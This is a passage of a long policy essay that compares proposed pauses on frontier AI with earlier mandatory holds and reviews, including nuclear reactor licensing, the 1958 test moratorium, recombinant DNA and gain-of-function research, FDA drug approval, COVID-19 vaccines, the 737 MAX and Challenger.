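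Southern Nuclear knew for ten years that it would have to stop before loading fuel, so it could include the stop in its construction schedule and loan agreements, and no investor would have read it as a sign of trouble. But when an AI company announces an unexpected pause, outsiders may wonder what went wrong.

The NRC also wrote the criteria before it or the company knew the results. If it had waited, the company would have had a strong reason to argue for a standard that its finished plant already met, and a nervous regulator could just as easily have raised the standard. The collider reviewers had no limit set in advance.

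The burden of proof is on the operator. If a test result is missing, the plant stays shut, and the inspector doesn't have to show that anything is dangerous. This rule depends on the regulator's power to refuse. Without that power, the operator would only have to report on the 398 items, and a company paying $2 million a day in interest might well file its reports after starting up.

### The dispute over delay

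Vogtle's final wait cost little, but the review before it took years. Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that approvals for new US nuclear facilities have typically taken several years. The NRC bills applicants by the hour and raised its standard rate to $337 for 2026. At that rate, a review taking 200,000 staff hours would cost $67 million. That could bankrupt a start-up with a small reactor, but it is about 0.2% of what Vogtle's new units cost, so for a large plant delay matters more than fees.

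In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). He accused the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without properly considering the harm that caution did to the country. As evidence, he pointed out that 133 of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978 were later finished, while only two of those authorised since then had entered commercial operation. He also argued that other energy sources carry risks, such as pollution, and that hourly billing rewarded the agency for slow reviews.

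The reactor count is weaker evidence than it looks, because utilities cancelled dozens of orders in the 1970s and 1980s as growth in electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose. Construction problems and the 2017 bankruptcy of Westinghouse, which had designed the reactors, also contributed a lot to Vogtle's troubles. But the complaint has some substance. When it proposed new rules in July 2026, the NRC acknowledged that some design changes it had to review at Vogtle "may not have been important to safety", according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. A regulator also has a reason to be too slow, since it gets blamed for an accident but seldom for the pollution when a delayed reactor keeps a coal plant running.

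The order called for final decisions within 18 months on applications for new reactors, and within a year on applications to keep existing ones running. These deadlines could be paused only if the applicant was at fault. The NRC had until 23 November 2026 to finish rewriting its rules.

By then the NRC had made part of the change. Caps on its fees took effect in August, but it left fixed deadlines for decisions to a later rule (PolicyRisk, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*). The July proposal runs to more than 550 pages, and NRC officials estimated that it could save the agency and industry up to $1.86 billion (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). In October the NRC made it easier for companies to reuse safety evidence from government demonstration reactors. It also set schedules for contested hearings, which had often taken years,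 with the aim of finishing most in about a year (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*, 2026). In November it limited the work of its independent safety committee to novel or safety-significant questions (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy in September that the overhaul would continue well into 2027. He thought the agency was getting closer to the 18-month target.

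The stop before operation remains in place so far. The NRC's newer rules for advanced reactors, Part 53 in the eCFR, contain the same ban on operating before the finding. If the NRC missed a deadline set by the executive order, it would be limited in the fees it could collect, but the reactor would still have to wait. The proposed US framework for AI that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised would instead let the developer go ahead.

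Critics of the order worry more about who controls the regulator. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said in September that Trump's nuclear orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly by making it submit rule changes to the White House. Nieh rejected this in his interview with Murphy, saying that the NRC still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026) reports that he had made the same point in April, adding that the agency's technical judgements tend to survive review by other parts of government. But Nieh is defending his own agency, and Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025. Nieh's claim will be better tested when the NRC has to refuse a reactor that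 the White House wants.

### The test moratorium

No regulator could stop a superpower from testing a bomb. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the West did. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of about 170 land stations could detect explosions down to roughly five kilotons. The United States and Britain then offered to suspend tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would begin.

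The approaching date set off a rush of tests. The United States exploded more than thirty devices in Nevada in the seven weeks before it. The Soviet Union also tested heavily that autumn, and tested twice more in the first days of November. All three countries then stopped testing for nearly three years.

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without signing an agreement. Nobody built the network of monitoring stations that scientists had proposed, because the two sides could not agree on inspections and new American data suggested that small underground explosions would be harder to detect than the scientists had thought. The three governments had no shared definition of a test. The Los Alamos laboratory secretly ran several dozen experiments in which the nuclear reaction released less energy than a pound of TNT, and the US government decided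 that these did not count as tests.

Countries also did not have to show anything before they resumed testing. In December 1959 President Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume, though he promised to give notice. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 10 July 1961, with a crisis building over Berlin, Khrushchev told his weapons scientists that they would resume testing in the autumn. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, passed him a note objecting, and Khrushchev rebuked him in front of the others. Soviet diplomats kept negotiating in Geneva for weeks afterward.

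The Soviet government announced on 30 August that it would resume testing and exploded a bomb on 1 September. By early November it had carried out more than fifty tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. The United States had taken the moratorium more seriously and so was less ready when it ended. It resumed underground tests within two weeks, but it had let its preparations for atmospheric tests lapse and did not hold one until April 1962.

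There is no good evidence that either side broke the moratorium by secretly testing weapons, though people often blame its failure on the lack of verification. Khrushchev left the moratorium openly. Detection stations would have picked up the explosion on 1 September, but he had already announced it, and they would probably have missed the seven weeks of preparation.

In August 1963 the same three governments signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It was legally binding, and a country could withdraw only by giving three months' notice and citing extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. The negotiators avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving out underground tests. An explosion in the air scatters debris that can be detected from outside the testing country's borders, so checking for violations didn't require inspectors on Soviet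 soil.

All three have kept to the treaty. France and China refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty also did little to slow weapons development, since the United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and carried out most of their tests after 1963.

### Which of the two an AI pause would resemble

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could work towards "release gate" regulation, in which a regulator decides from independent tests whether a company may deploy a high-risk model. He also proposes that developers submit safety cases before training begins, as nuclear operators do for their plants. The comparison appeals to him because frontier AI depends on enormous data centres and on chips from very few manufacturers, so a government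 can find the companies it needs to regulate. This helps a regulator identify which models must wait, but the regulator still has to decide what to test them for.

The NRC could write hundreds of detailed criteria in 2012 for Unit 3, which started a decade later, because the physics did not change and engineers had spent half a century learning how such reactors fail. Unit 4, which had the same design, went through the same procedure a year after Unit 3. A list of tests for an AI model that was meant to be complete but was written ten years ahead, or even two, would probably leave out abilities that nobody had thought of. A legislature could still settle in advance who decides, the minimum time they have and who carries the burden of proof, and let the regulator update the tests for each generation of models.

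Waiting could also let an AI developer's competitors catch up, a risk that Georgia Power, Vogtle's main owner, did not face. The utility is a regulated monopoly, so no competitor could take its customers while Unit 3 stood idle. An AI developer whose rivals are a few months behind could lose its lead during a single three-month hold point of the British kind. Its position is closer to Khrushchev's or Kennedy's, and formal models of races start from that problem. Unlike the superpowers, however, companies in one country have a government that can make them all wait under the same law. A foreign developer outside that law could carry on, as France did when it tested a bomb in 1960 during the moratorium.

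A required pause might also repeat the bargain of 1963, when the superpowers stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but carried on underground. Public releases, like atmospheric tests, are easy for outsiders to see, so a rule that covered only releases would be the easiest to enforce. Developers could comply fully and still use unreleased models internally.

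## Biology and medicine: how emergency pauses became permanent review

When the Soviet Union left the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, nothing replaced it for two years. A voluntary halt that scientists called in molecular biology in 1974 ended better. By 1976, rules and a review committee had replaced it, and the committee went on reviewing experiments for more than forty years. Later US pauses on research that makes viruses more dangerous have not led to a system as stable. Drug companies face fixed waiting periods, and in 2020 vaccine makers kept to one that the US president wanted removed.

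### The recombinant DNA halt

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By the summer of 1973, researchers in California had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut, and the bacteria had copied and used it. Some biologists feared that a later experiment might put a cancer gene or a toxin into a microbe that could spread. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, had already postponed some of his work with a tumour virus after a colleague raised this worry.

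In a July 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the halt would delay worthwhile research.

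They also planned how the halt would end. They asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. A biologist who postponed an experiment that July therefore knew roughly when scientists would reconsider it and who would write the guidelines.

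Many scientists protested, but scientists everywhere observed the halt, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this can only mean that no breach became known.

About 150 scientists met with lawyers and 16 journalists in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. After four days the scientists agreed, though not unanimously, to let research resume under strict guidelines, which NIH issued in July 1976. The guidelines matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on exit (P4). They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work. At the second of three levels of weakening, on average only one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside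 the laboratory. NIH banned a few types of experiment.

NIH could amend the guidelines as evidence came in. Within a few years the dangers looked minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules until most experiments needed no central review. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee turned to gene therapy and debated proposed human trials in public. In 2019 NIH ended the committee's review of individual trials, which the drug regulator also reviewed, then renamed the committee and gave it a general advisory role.

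Fifty years later, the guidelines that resulted from the seven-month halt still apply to institutions that take NIH money. In August 2026, NIH proposed in a *Request for Comment* (2026) to replace them with a policy on all biohazards. The new policy would cover natural disease agents and toxins as well as modified organisms, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026).

Laboratories complied in large part because NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support from anyone who broke the rules. Few laboratories could do the work, and the people who ran them mostly knew one another. The halt also cost little, because nobody had a product to sell yet. Genentech, the first company created to exploit the technique, was founded in April 1976.

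Competition soon strained the rules. In early 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The researchers later said they had destroyed the clones. Frontier AI developers are also few, but they don't depend on public grants, and a pause would delay products that customers are already waiting for.

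The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda, and critics have complained about this ever since. The narrow agenda probably helped 150 people to agree in four days. But the Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme to use the same techniques in weapons, and containment rules for well-meaning laboratories did nothing to prevent it. Critics also objected that most of the people deciding whether to resume the experiments wanted to do them themselves. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, held up the riskier experiments for several months until a panel of residents had considered them, and then passed its own ordinance.

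### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily, often to learn what a natural strain might do next. In 2011 scientists in Rotterdam and Wisconsin disclosed that they had altered bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to such experiments in January 2012 and later extended it to a year.

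In October 2014, after a summer of accidents in federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. The pause at first affected about twenty projects, and NIH let roughly half of them resume as exceptions. In December 2017, the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

Under the new system, an agency that wanted to fund an experiment first judged whether it might produce an enhanced pandemic pathogen. A panel at the health department reviewed the experiment only if the agency thought it might. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reports that the panel saw only "a handful" of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The usual count is three, which might mean that such experiments are rare or that funding agencies seldom referred their own projects. Outsiders had little chance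 of finding out which, because the government published neither the names of the panel's members nor its reasoning.

The most bitter dispute is over bat coronavirus experiments that NIH funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 a group of NIH staff considered whether the pause covered the experiments and let them go ahead after an informal review, according to emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group with a strong view on the matter. NIH has maintained that the work did not meet its definition of research that it had to stop or refer, but even if that is right, NIH was applying its own definition to its own grants.

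The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already written procedures for it (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but they took 441 days.

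The result is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). It bans federal funding for research likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe more transmissible or reviving an extinct one, if serious harm to society could follow. For research that only might have such an outcome, a single new review body must first advise the funding agency. The body should answer within 90 days where practicable, and it must name its members and report publicly each year.

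Scientists have to certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and the review body can audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. An institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false answer. The audits fix a weakness in the 2017 system, under which an experiment that nobody flagged got no review.

The policy keeps the 2025 suspension in force until the review body exists and agencies have issued guidance on how to comply. The body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, although another passage allows 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. An NIH notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), confirmed that flagged projects would stay paused in the meantime. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, listed them as still paused in mid-November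 and included no notice putting the policy into effect.

The suspension has stopped 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable (Huxiu, *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026). The Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch has long argued for tighter control of risky pathogen research, but he thinks the new policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, believes it is meant to scare scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the United States should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

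In 1974, biologists could tell from an experiment's plan whether it belonged to one of Berg's two types. Part of the trouble in 2026 is that the definition requires them to predict whether an experiment might have "significant negative societal consequences". A rule that covered only "dangerous" AI models would have the same problem.

The policy also leaves out most privately funded research, for which the government has promised only to explore further measures. The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a Senate bill that Congress has not passed, would move decisions on federal funding from the agencies to a new Life Sciences Research Security Board.

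### Deadlines in drug regulation

A company that wants to test a new drug on people for the first time in the United States must send its laboratory data and trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and wait 30 days. It may then begin unless the FDA has forbidden the trial by imposing a clinical hold. To sell the drug later, the company needs the FDA's explicit approval.

Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence thin and repeatedly sent the application back as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and it eventually harmed thousands of children. Kelsey had kept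 it off the US market, but a less persistent reviewer could have let it through by doing nothing. In 1962 Congress required companies to get FDA approval before selling a drug.

Proposals to license AI models would use the same default. What happens at the deadline matters just as much for the 30-day US review window for AI.

Requiring a regulator's approval makes patients wait longer for new drugs. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge drug companies fees, and the agency accepted review deadlines in return. Since a revision in 1997, the targets have been 10 months for a standard application and six for a priority one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug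 or asking for more evidence, so it never has to approve a drug to finish on time, but reviewers who still have doubts come under pressure as the deadline approaches.

In 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, tested whether that pressure mattered. They collected approval times for all the new drugs the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, compared them before and after deadlines were introduced, and checked which drugs later had safety problems. With deadlines in force, approvals clustered in the last two months before the due date. MM+M reported that 14% of the 97 drugs approved in that window since 1993 later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of 216 drugs approved at other times.

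Those percentages are about 14 drugs in the first group and 7 in the second, so a few errors could change the result a lot. If four of the 14 belonged in the second group, the ratio between the two rates would fall from more than four to about two. FDA staff disputed some of the data in a reply to the journal. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected some entries but stood by their conclusion. In 2012 Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer analysis that again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

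The deadline may not have caused the difference, since the FDA might approve easy cases early and leave the doubtful ones for the final weeks. But the comparison group also included drugs approved after a missed deadline, which were presumably no easier and should also have done badly if difficulty were the whole explanation. The study is small and observational, but it is the best evidence available on how deadlines affect safety decisions. It doesn't show that deadlines harmed patients overall, because earlier access to good drugs also saves lives. Carpenter and his co-authors wanted to keep reviews fast by "relying more on staffing and less on deadlines", as Psychiatric Times quoted them.

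A maximum time for the reviewer pushes doubtful cases towards a decision before the doubts are resolved, whereas a minimum time for the developer gives the reviewer time without pressing anybody to stop looking. The invented rule for Larch used only a minimum.

### The vaccine makers who waited

By September 2020 several companies were testing COVID-19 vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers, and President Trump was suggesting that one might be ready before the election on 3 November. On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, signed a joint pledge to ask for approval or emergency authorisation only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective by the standards of expert regulators such as the FDA. The pledge set no minimum waiting period.

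The FDA wanted half of the volunteers in a COVID-19 vaccine trial to have been followed for at least two months after their final dose, and at least five severe cases of COVID-19 in the placebo group, according to GBH's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). This made authorisation before the US election unlikely. Regulatory Focus' *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020) notes that the *New York Times* reported on 5 October that the White House had blocked the guidance. Two officials told GBH, however, that it had only been under review.

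The next day the FDA published its criteria anyway, in an appendix to briefing papers for a meeting of its outside advisers (Fierce Pharma, *After White House seeks to block tougher COVID-19 vaccine guidelines*). The White House approved the guidance shortly afterwards (The Washington Post, *White House clears Food and Drug Administration coronavirus vaccine standards*). That night Trump called it "just another political hit job" in a tweet (quoted in AFP, *US agency wants 2 months safety data before approving COVID-19 vaccine*, 2020).

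The guidance was not binding, as Roll Call's *FDA releases high coronavirus vaccine standards despite White House resistance* (2020) noted, but no company applied early. Pfizer, which was in the lead, said in mid-October that it would not have enough safety data until the third week of November. On 9 November it announced that its vaccine was more than 90% effective. It applied on 20 November, with the two months of follow-up complete, and received authorisation on 11 December. Moderna's followed a week later.

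The pledge was easier to keep because the FDA would judge any application against its own guidance, so an early one would probably have failed in public. Waiting also didn't threaten Pfizer's lead over Moderna, because each company had to wait two months from its own trial injections. The pledge in turn protected the FDA, because an administration in a hurry might have overruled its regulator but would have struggled to authorise a vaccine whose maker refused to apply.

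Russia had approved a vaccine in August, before its large trial, and China was already giving vaccines to selected groups. Neither country's vaccines could enter the US market without the FDA's permission, so Pfizer did not lose American customers to a foreign rival while it waited.

The harm caused by the wait is hard to estimate. Pfizer applied eleven days after announcing its first results, so the follow-up rule delayed the application by at most eleven days from that point. Without the FDA's demands, Pfizer might also have analysed its results sooner, since it had dropped plans for an earlier look at the data. In January 2021, about 3,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19, and starting the whole vaccination campaign eleven days earlier could have saved thousands of lives. The wait probably caused far fewer deaths than that, because factories could not make enough doses that winter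 and earlier permission would have brought forward only the few in stock.

In return, the FDA could rule out common delayed side effects, since most serious reactions to vaccines appear within about six weeks. But two months of follow-up could not reveal rare side effects. If a trial vaccinates 20,000 people and none has a particular reaction, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 6,700. The Johnson & Johnson vaccine caused dangerous blood clots in a few people per million. Doctors noticed them in spring 2021, after millions had received it, and US regulators paused its use for ten days.

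The FDA was also trying to raise public confidence, and *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance* (Mezher, 2020) connects the two-month rule with that aim. In polls, the share of Americans willing to be vaccinated fell to about half in September and recovered to about 60% by late November. The excellent trial results came out in between, so the rule can explain at most part of the recovery.

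### Stop authority, scope and visibility

| Case | Who could stop the work | What had to wait | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | At first nobody; from 1976 NIH, through its grants | Two types of experiment, then graded classes | The guidelines and the committee's meetings |
| Gain-of-function research, from 2014 | The White House and the funding agencies | Work on three viruses; since 2026, work on any biological agent that risks one of seven outcomes | Very little under the 2017 system; members' names and a yearly report under the 2026 policy |
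| New drugs | The FDA, by law | Every first human trial and every new drug | Approvals and the reasons for them; few refusals until 2025 |
| COVID-19 vaccines, 2020 | The FDA, supported by the companies' pledge | Every vaccine seeking US authorisation | The two-month standard, the trial data and the advisers' meeting |

NIH controlled grants that researchers needed, and the FDA controlled companies' access to the US market. Market control suits an AI pause better, since no single funder pays for frontier models. But it applies later than funding conditions do, when developers may already be using a model internally. NIH could set conditions before an experiment began, which mattered because a microbe could escape from a laboratory that never sold anything.

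The drug rules are the broadest of the four in one respect, because they cover every new drug, including those nobody suspects of being harmful. They are also easy to apply, because a company always knows whether it is about to test or sell a new drug. The gain-of-function rules were meant to cover only a small number of experiments, but their vagueness has caused more trouble than the drug rules' breadth, and scientists and officials have argued for over a decade about which experiments should count.

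The FDA routinely published papers for its advisers, and in 2020 this let it get around the White House and make its two-month standard public. Pfizer's investors, rival companies and outside scientists could then check whether an application met the standard. The health department's panel on dangerous pathogens didn't have outsiders checking its decisions in this way. If an official had pressed it to approve an experiment, hardly anyone outside would have known there was a decision to question.

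## Aviation, spaceflight and chemical plants: how required reviews fail

A required review gives someone the chance to refuse approval, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, but it does not ensure that the reviewer will see the danger or act on it. Boeing's 737 MAX passed a five-year review by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before two of the planes crashed and killed 346 people. The space shuttle *Challenger* passed every stage of NASA's launch review in January 1986 and broke apart 73 seconds into its flight.

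### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new aircraft model, the FAA must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. According to the FAA, its staff review the design and how the manufacturer plans to show that the design meets the regulations. Ground and flight tests follow. The FAA also evaluates how airlines will maintain and operate the aircraft, and works with foreign regulators deciding whether to accept it. Each finished aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate.

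Certifying a new aircraft type takes five to nine years. A manufacturer that modifies an existing type can apply for an amended certificate, which usually takes three to five. Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX, an update of a 1967 design. It applied in January 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017.

The FAA delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees, who act on the agency's behalf. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reported that Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees, while the FAA office that supervised them had 47 staff. Delegation dates from the 1920s and is sensible because the people who know an aircraft best usually work for the company that built it. But they also depend on that company for their pay and promotion.

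### What the FAA did not know about the MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, it could push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight. This happened on two flights that crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

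The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how warnings stayed inside Boeing. In a 2012 simulator session, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation, a result he called "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this evidence, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the agency.

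Minutes of a June 2013 meeting at Boeing record a warning that calling MCAS a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Staff decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and one of the FAA's representatives agreed. In March 2016 Boeing approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. FAA test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

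The FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself, but late in the process it handed final approval back to Boeing (Insurance Journal, 2020). By 2016 the agency had delegated 87% of the certification work, including the plans that covered MCAS (Fierce Electronics, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*). Boeing submitted its formal safety assessments of MCAS in the last four months of the five-year process, and FAA managers told the inspector general that such timing "isn't unusual".

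Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was selling a competing aircraft. The MAX programme's managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA's representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure". Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed that training.

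The grounding that followed the crashes cost Boeing around $20 billion. In the earlier Larch calculation, the developer released too soon because most of the harm would fall on others. Boeing bore a large part of the cost itself and still cut corners, apparently because its decision-makers thought a crash was unlikely. Making companies pay for disasters does little good if their managers underestimate the risk.

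In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one to stand trial. The certification process was also part of the problem. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The FAA relied on Boeing to identify significant changes, and Boeing had not listed MCAS as one.

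After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An internal FAA report on MCAS was still under management review when the second aircraft crashed. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so, and cleared it to fly again in November 2020.

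### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA can still delegate work to company employees, but it must now approve each of them, and companies face penalties for interfering with them (AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*). Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, according to a summary by the office of Senator Cantwell, one of the law's sponsors. The FAA must update its guidance on how pilots interact with cockpit systems (the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*).

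The FAA now does more of the certification work itself. When it certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after almost a decade, it said that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and safety assessments (FAA, 2026). In October it certified the MAX 10, the first airliner certified under the law's full requirements (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). But Congress had voted in 2022 to exempt the MAX 10 from an updated standard for cockpit alerts (Air Data News, *FAA to review Boeing 737 MAX 10 crew alerting system*). In exchange, the whole MAX fleet must have extra protection against false sensor readings by October 2029, eleven years after the first crash.

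The FAA has also found a way to test whether it can trust delegated checks. From September 2025, it and Boeing alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for some new aircraft. The FAA (2026) reported similar findings on production quality whether it or Boeing did the checking, and in July it returned the job to Boeing for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. These checks establish whether an aircraft matches an approved design, so they would not have caught MCAS, which was part of the design. The agency is also short of inspectors, who in March were struggling to complete all required safety inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026).

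### The night before *Challenger*

NASA's flight readiness review had four levels. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed the certificates and passed them up to the shuttle programme manager. A senior official in Washington chaired the final review about two weeks before launch. A management team met again the day before launch to deal with anything new.

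The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings sealing the joints. In 1985, after hot gas had damaged the seals on one flight, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal warning that the problem had to be resolved or waived before each later flight. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, waived it six times in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that officials at the top two levels did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

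On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, feared that cold O-rings would seal too slowly. In a teleconference that evening, the company's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest the seals had been on any previous flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, rejected the reasoning. George Hardy, another NASA manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

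Thiokol's team left the call for half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing for a delay. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Mulloy's superior had already decided not to raise the matter with the next level, so the officials who gave final approval never learned that Thiokol had first recommended a delay.

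Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers could not prove it. One flight had seal damage at 75°F, which seemed to undermine the link with cold. A chart of all the flights, including those without damage, would have helped the engineers. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 flights, and seals were damaged on all four of the coldest but on only three of the other 19. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 250. This would not have proved that the seals would fail, but NASA's usual rule did not require the engineers to prove that.

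### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this decision for years. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster (Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*), she calls the underlying pattern the "normalization of deviance". People depart from their own safety standard, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually start to treat the departure as normal.

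The booster's designers had not expected hot gas to burn the O-rings. When it did, engineers ran tests, found that a ring could lose a lot of material and still seal, and accepted the damage as within a safe margin. They judged later damage against that margin instead of the original standard of no damage. Mason's team relied on the same tests the night before the launch.

The presidential commission mostly blamed poor communication and management. Vaughan thought that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that engineers had helped create the belief that damage to the seals was acceptable. In her view, replacing a few reckless managers would not have solved the problem. The two explanations are compatible, since officials who had heard the engineers' objections might have delayed the launch even in an organisation that had grown used to damaged seals.

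The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss, but even if each flight had carried a 1 in 9 chance of disaster, there would have been about a 6% chance of all 24 flights being safe. NASA managers put the risk at around 1 in 100,000 per flight, and working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights before retiring them.

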